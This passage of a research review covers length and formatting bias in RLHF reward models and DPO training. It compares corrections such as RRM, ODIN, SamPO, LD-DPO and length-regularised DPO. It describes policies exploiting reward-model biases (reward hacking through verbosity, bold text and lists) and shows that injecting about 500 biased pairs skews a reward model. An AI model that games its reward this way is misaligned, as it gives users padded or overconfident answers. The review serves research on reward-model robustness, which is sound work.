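Answers were 29% shorter with RRM, yet both win rates rose, including the one not adjusted for length. In another test, each reward model selected the best of 64 answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, with no further training of the policy. The answers RRM selected averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary model, and had a higher win rate (63.0% against 57.6%). Because the candidates came from the same policy, the difference in length comes from the reward models alone.

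This experiment comes close to the comparison missing from *RLHF Workflow*. The two reward models share a base model and original data, and the one that favoured length more led to longer answers. But RRM also trained on more than three times as many examples and learned to check whether an answer is on topic, so length bias was not the only difference. The experiment used a single round of DPO, so it doesn't show whether RRM would stop answers from getting longer over several rounds. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective in its own experiments.

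RRM's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.15%, against 80.61% for the ordinary model, but on reasoning it was lower than the ordinary model's, at 90.6% against 94.6%. Liu and colleagues also warn that some qualities, such as safety, matter whatever the prompt, so a tie between a safe and an unsafe off-topic answer teaches the model to ignore the difference in safety.

### Bold text, lists and other shortcuts

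A reward model without length bias can still have other biases that a policy can exploit just as easily. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested for these in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed only that feature, and counted how often a model preferred the original, with ties counting as half. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | RLHFlow's Bradley-Terry model (%) | ArmoRM (%) |
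|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 68.5 | 50.5 |
| Emojis | 86.8 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 28.5 | 34.5 |
| Links | 87.3 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 88.8 | 59.5 | 28.5 |

ArmoRM was almost neutral toward lists and emojis but scored bold text higher nearly every time. Its verbosity correction could hardly have prevented this, since bold type adds almost nothing to an answer's length. Nadaf also found that ArmoRM rewards formatting, but based this on only two pairs.

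The experiment had no equivalent test for length. Instead, Zhang and colleagues compared the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets. In Chatbot Arena user votes, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In GPT-4's judgements on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap was smaller in a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt, at 198 against 175. Zhang and colleagues suggest that biases are weaker there because GPT-4 rated specific qualities, such as honesty and truthfulness, before anyone derived an overall preference. This somewhat supports the idea behind ArmoRM, although different models wrote the answers in each dataset.

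Very little biased data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of about 72,000 comparisons, then added pairs in which the answer with bold text always won. Adding about 500 of these pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

They then trained policies against a reward model with injected biases towards bold text and lists. The SFT model used bold text in 0.4% of its answers. Offline DPO raised the share to 4.2%, and three rounds of iterative DPO with the same total number of prompts raised it to 26.9%. Unlike the 2024 recipe, this experiment updated the reference model after each round, which allows such changes to accumulate. But RLHFlow's released model, trained with a fixed reference and no injected bias, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. The same amplification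 could affect length, though the experiment did not measure it.

Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's approach to formatting. Their reward model has two outputs, whose sum is the full reward during training. An extra loss term pushes the first output's correlation with the number of bold words or list items towards zero, and the second output's correlation towards a high value. The first output can then serve as the reward on its own. (The paper names the second output here, which must be a slip.) The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair that contained either feature reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected model.

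The two-output method requires researchers to name each unwanted feature in advance and find a way to count it. *HARVE* (2026) instead uses a small set of example pairs to find several directions in a reward model's internal representation that are associated with reward hacking, then removes them from the final scoring layer. ArmoRM's correction is a simpler edit of the same kind, since subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of one set of final-layer weights from another. *HARVE* tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of hacking and found severe failures on some of them. Its analysis suggests several directions together capture reward hacking better than isolated surface features such as length.

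## What have other researchers found about the cause and the remedy?

Dong and colleagues suspected that the reward model made answers longer. Other researchers have studied the same growth under other training methods, and they disagree about how much biased preference data, the DPO loss and judges that favour long answers each contribute to it.

### Biased data and reward models

Seven months before *RLHF Workflow*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in detail in *A Long Way to Go* that the reward model was responsible for longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward model's scores directly instead of ranked pairs. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions with human judgements), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions with upvotes), and from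 59 to 94 on RLCD (synthetic dialogues).

"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and calculating the gain within each bin. On WebGPT, the gain within bins was only 2% of the total, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. The within-bin share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

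They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(a) = 1 - \left|\frac{|a|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$. On WebGPT, a policy trained on this reward beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer answers than the policy trained on the length reward (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, even a crude reward for length can add some useful content.

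Their reward models depended on length far more than RLHFlow's did. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack, compared with 0.06 for RLHFlow's reward model. A correlation of 0.72 could easily account for most of the growth in length, but a correlation of 0.06 is much weaker evidence for that explanation.

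Balancing the training pairs, so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation barely changed. On Stack, however, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

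In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues report that DPO raised average response length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increases were smaller than with PPO in every case, but they conclude that DPO probably has similar problems. These runs had no separate reward model, so they can't show whether the growth came from the preference pairs or from the DPO loss.

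Other groups tried to remove the effect of length from the reward model. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounding factor and reports rewards spread more evenly across lengths. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the two-output design that Zhang and colleagues later adapted for bold text. One output scores length and the other scores quality, with an extra loss term to keep their weights orthogonal. Only the quality score is used to train the policy.

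This cut the Kendall rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01 and lowered accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Yet the quality score was right on 82.4% of test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and on 45.4% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so ODIN must have chosen it in about 73%, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. A likely reason is that ODIN, like ArmoRM's correction, removes the correlation across many prompts but not within each one.

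ODIN gave better results than a length penalty in policy training. Eight students compared answers to 60 prompts, with models matched for average answer length, and preferred the answers from ODIN-trained models.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found signs of the same bias in reward models built on newer language models. They replaced each prompt in a test set with an empty or unrelated one. The reward models still preferred the same answer in at least 85% of cases, and their accuracy stayed around 60%, the same as if they had always chosen the longer answer. But an answer's fluency and formatting also stay the same when the prompt changes, so the test doesn't isolate length. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair of answers in two versions, one where the better answer was longer and one where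 it was shorter. Most of the reward models scored below 60% on these pairs.

### Does the DPO loss favour long answers?

A small length bias in the preference data can lead to much longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on HH-RLHF, where preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and on Reddit summaries, where the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO produced answers about twice as long as the preferred or rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the policy producing answers of lengths that the data hardly covers, where nothing in the data corrects its preference for longer answers.

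Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, blame the loss as well. The reward that DPO implies for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$s_\theta(a) = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

Here $a_t$ is token $t$ and $a_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose the average log-ratio is 0.05 per token and $\eta = 0.1$. A 300-token answer then has an implied reward of 1.5 and a 100-token answer has 0.5, although training has changed both by the same amount per token. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long winning answers and underestimates that of short ones. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer and sums only their log-ratios.

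In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose LD-DPO, which keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. A coefficient between 0 and 1 sets that weight, with 1 giving ordinary DPO and 0 ignoring the extra tokens. The table shows AlpacaEval-2 results for DPO and LD-DPO after training on UltraFeedback.

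| Starting model | Training | Length (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-13B-SFT | None | 262 | 10.0 |
| Tulu-2-13B-SFT | DPO | 372 | 15.0 |
| Tulu-2-13B-SFT | SamPO | 339 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 326 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 393 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0 |

LD-DPO also shortened answers without lowering the Arena-Hard score. It scored 28.0% with answers of 485 tokens, while DPO scored 27.6% with 560. RLHFlow's penalty lowered the score on that benchmark by seven points, but it shortened answers much more.

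SamPO's results are less uniform. It cut answers on HH-RLHF from 250 to 113 tokens and won more often, but its Reddit summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54). When Lu and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average length hardly changed, going from 421 tokens to 422. In the LD-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO increased length by 21% with the same model and dataset. The loss was the same, so other training or sampling choices must also affect length.

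The theoretical arguments have weaknesses too. The derivation of DPO requires the sum over tokens, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Shortening the sum changes the reward the policy fits, so it may improve training without showing that the original objective favours length.

The LD-DPO paper argues from gradients. The loss is more sensitive to whichever answer has the lower probability, which is usually the longer one. But this holds only when the gradient is taken with respect to the probabilities themselves. With respect to log-probabilities, the winner and the loser have gradients of equal size and opposite sign:

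$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a^w|x)} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a^l|x)} = -\eta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(a^l) - s_\theta(a^w)\big)$$

A long answer can still affect the model's parameters more because more tokens contribute to its log-probability. This is closer to the SamPO argument.

The DPO loss can't be the only cause, since PPO doesn't use it and lengthened answers more in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. The RRM experiment also suggests this, because changing only the reward model shortened the answers of DPO-trained policies by 29%.

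*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It compares iterative DPO, which uses an external reward model, with SPA, in which the policy ranks its own answers by the implied reward. After four rounds, SPA's answers averaged 2,412 characters and iterative DPO's averaged 1,709. A token sum that favours length would explain the difference. But the policy had also learned its implied reward from UltraFeedback, where preferred answers are longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

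### Penalising length in the loss or in the ranking

Park and colleagues build the penalty into DPO itself. They start from the usual RLHF objective but replace the reward $r(x,a)$ with $r(x,a) - \alpha|a|$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(a|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(a|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - \alpha|a|}{\eta}\right)$$

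Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \eta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)} + \eta\log Z(x) + \alpha|a|$$

The $Z(x)$ term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula as before, but the length term doesn't, so the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(a^w) - s_\theta(a^l) + \alpha(|a^w| - |a^l|)\big)$$

When the winner is longer, the length term supplies part of its lead, so the policy update is smaller. At the start of training, both implied rewards are zero and the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\alpha(|a^w| - |a^l|))$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this factor is 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer, 0.5 if the two responses are equally long and 0.73 if the winner is 100 tokens shorter.

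RLHFlow's length penalty can reverse which answer in a pair is preferred, but it leaves the loss unchanged. Park's loss always keeps the scorer's or human rater's original preference and corrects for length when the policy learns from it.

Park's length-regularised models had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on the Reddit summaries than DPO models that reached the same length through a stronger KL penalty. Park's models also moved further from the SFT model. A stronger KL penalty is therefore a crude way to control length, because it also limits useful changes.

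*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, from June 2024, applies this loss in rounds and is the closest parallel to the RLHFlow experiment. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, OpenChat-3.5, and used Starling-RM-34B to rank two answers per prompt. They left the penalty out of the first round and set $\alpha = 0.02$ afterwards. The table gives answer lengths on AlpacaEval-2 in characters.

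| Training | Average length | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| One round of DPO | about 2,060 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 |

(The paper's text gives a length-controlled win rate of 12% for three unpenalised rounds. This is probably a slip for the 12-point gap between the two win rates.)

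The growth over rounds is much clearer here than in RLHFlow's own figures. One reason may be that this recipe used the previous round's policy as the reference, which lets the drift accumulate. The penalty stopped nearly all growth after the first round and raised the Arena-Hard score, whereas RLHFlow's penalty lowered it. The researchers found meaningless repetition in their unpenalised answers, which may explain the difference. RLHFlow's unpenalised answers, at very roughly 2,600 characters, probably contained less padding. However, both three-round models scored below the one-round model on Arena-Hard, so further rounds did not improve that score even with the penalty. Accuracy on GSM-8K also fell over the penalised rounds, from 73.7% to 65.8%.

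Kim and colleagues tested RLHFlow's formula and wrote that it "often fails". After four rounds, it reduced average length only from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 13.1% to 12.2%. Park's loss did slightly better, with an average length of 1,613 characters and a win rate of 13.1%.

Their setting limited the effect that the ranking penalty could have. They sampled two answers per prompt, so even ranking by length alone would produce an average gap of about 1.13 standard deviations, on the bell-curve assumption used earlier, compared with 2.85 between the best and worst of eight. They also used a different reward model, PairRM, so a coefficient of 0.001 may not have the same effect. They tried three coefficients in the first round, and the largest gave the longest answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. The result shows that the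 formula doesn't automatically transfer to other settings, but it doesn't contradict the 42% reduction that Dong and colleagues measured.

Kim and colleagues build directly on RLHFlow's length work. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* cites only one paper by Xiong and colleagues, from 2023, for iterative training, and takes its penalty from Park's line of work. Others had subtracted length from the reward before RLHFlow did so in May 2024. Singhal and colleagues tried a version in 2023, and Chen and colleagues tested the same linear formula in February 2024, with tokens instead of characters. RLHFlow added a test of the penalty as a filter on training pairs in iterative DPO.

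### Judges that reward length

A judge can make models wordier either by supplying the preferences used in training or by influencing which models developers choose to release. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for both UltraFeedback and the data behind Starling-RM-34B. On the second route, Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, among 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer.

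But GPT-4 doesn't always rate the longer answer higher. In the SamPO experiments on HH-RLHF, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens and beat the SFT model's 78.9% of the time, while DPO's averaged 250 tokens and won 74.5% of the time. One SimPO answer was "Sure!" where the preferred answer had offered to send links. A judge's bias therefore depends on the prompts and the answers it compares, and a correction fitted to one benchmark may not suit another.

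Arena-Hard later added an adjustment for length and formatting, which is essentially what Dong and colleagues had asked for. But their scores come from the unadjusted version, so the adjustment doesn't show how much of the penalised model's seven-point deficit came from the judge.

Chen and colleagues prefer to compare methods at the same average length rather than correct for length statistically. They train many models with different settings and plot win rate against average length. This requires more computation, but it doesn't depend on a regression to predict how a model would have scored with shorter answers.

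### When the longer answer is better

All of these remedies risk shortening answers that people want to be long. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague answers, and that some users ask for detail. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in human data, too weak to identify the preferred answer from length alone.

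The LD-DPO experiments support keeping some of this preference. Ignoring the tokens beyond the shorter answer's length never gave the best result. The best weight for those tokens was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that more capable models learn more from the extra text and so need less correction.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) aims to stop wordiness alone from leading a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer, a narrower goal than making reward independent of length. For each mathematics question, the researchers compare a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. This test is possible only where correctness is easy to check, which excludes much of ordinary conversation.

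Another approach is to let the prompt determine the right length. Cai and colleagues add examples with explicit length instructions to the preference data, so that a reward model learns to distinguish length requests from content quality. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to predict which qualities matter for each prompt, such as conciseness or depth, and write them into the system prompt. They match the overall mix of qualities to the original human preferences. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters and the length-controlled win rate was 15.2%, both better than the results of iterative DPO with either penalty. The method was not designed to control length, and it needs a strong language model to label the preferences and write the prompts.

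A length penalty can also do harm that measuring length won't reveal. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

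RLHFlow's penalty is roughly 0.4 points per 100 tokens, a tenth of the smaller value, although the two reward models may use different scales. Dong and colleagues checked for side effects partly with multiple-choice tests, and such tests did not detect the harm in this experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't be used to tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or removes too much. The difference may appear only in the new answers that the trained policy writes. They recommend testing a correction on the outputs of at least two policies, after optimisation or best-of-several selection, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.
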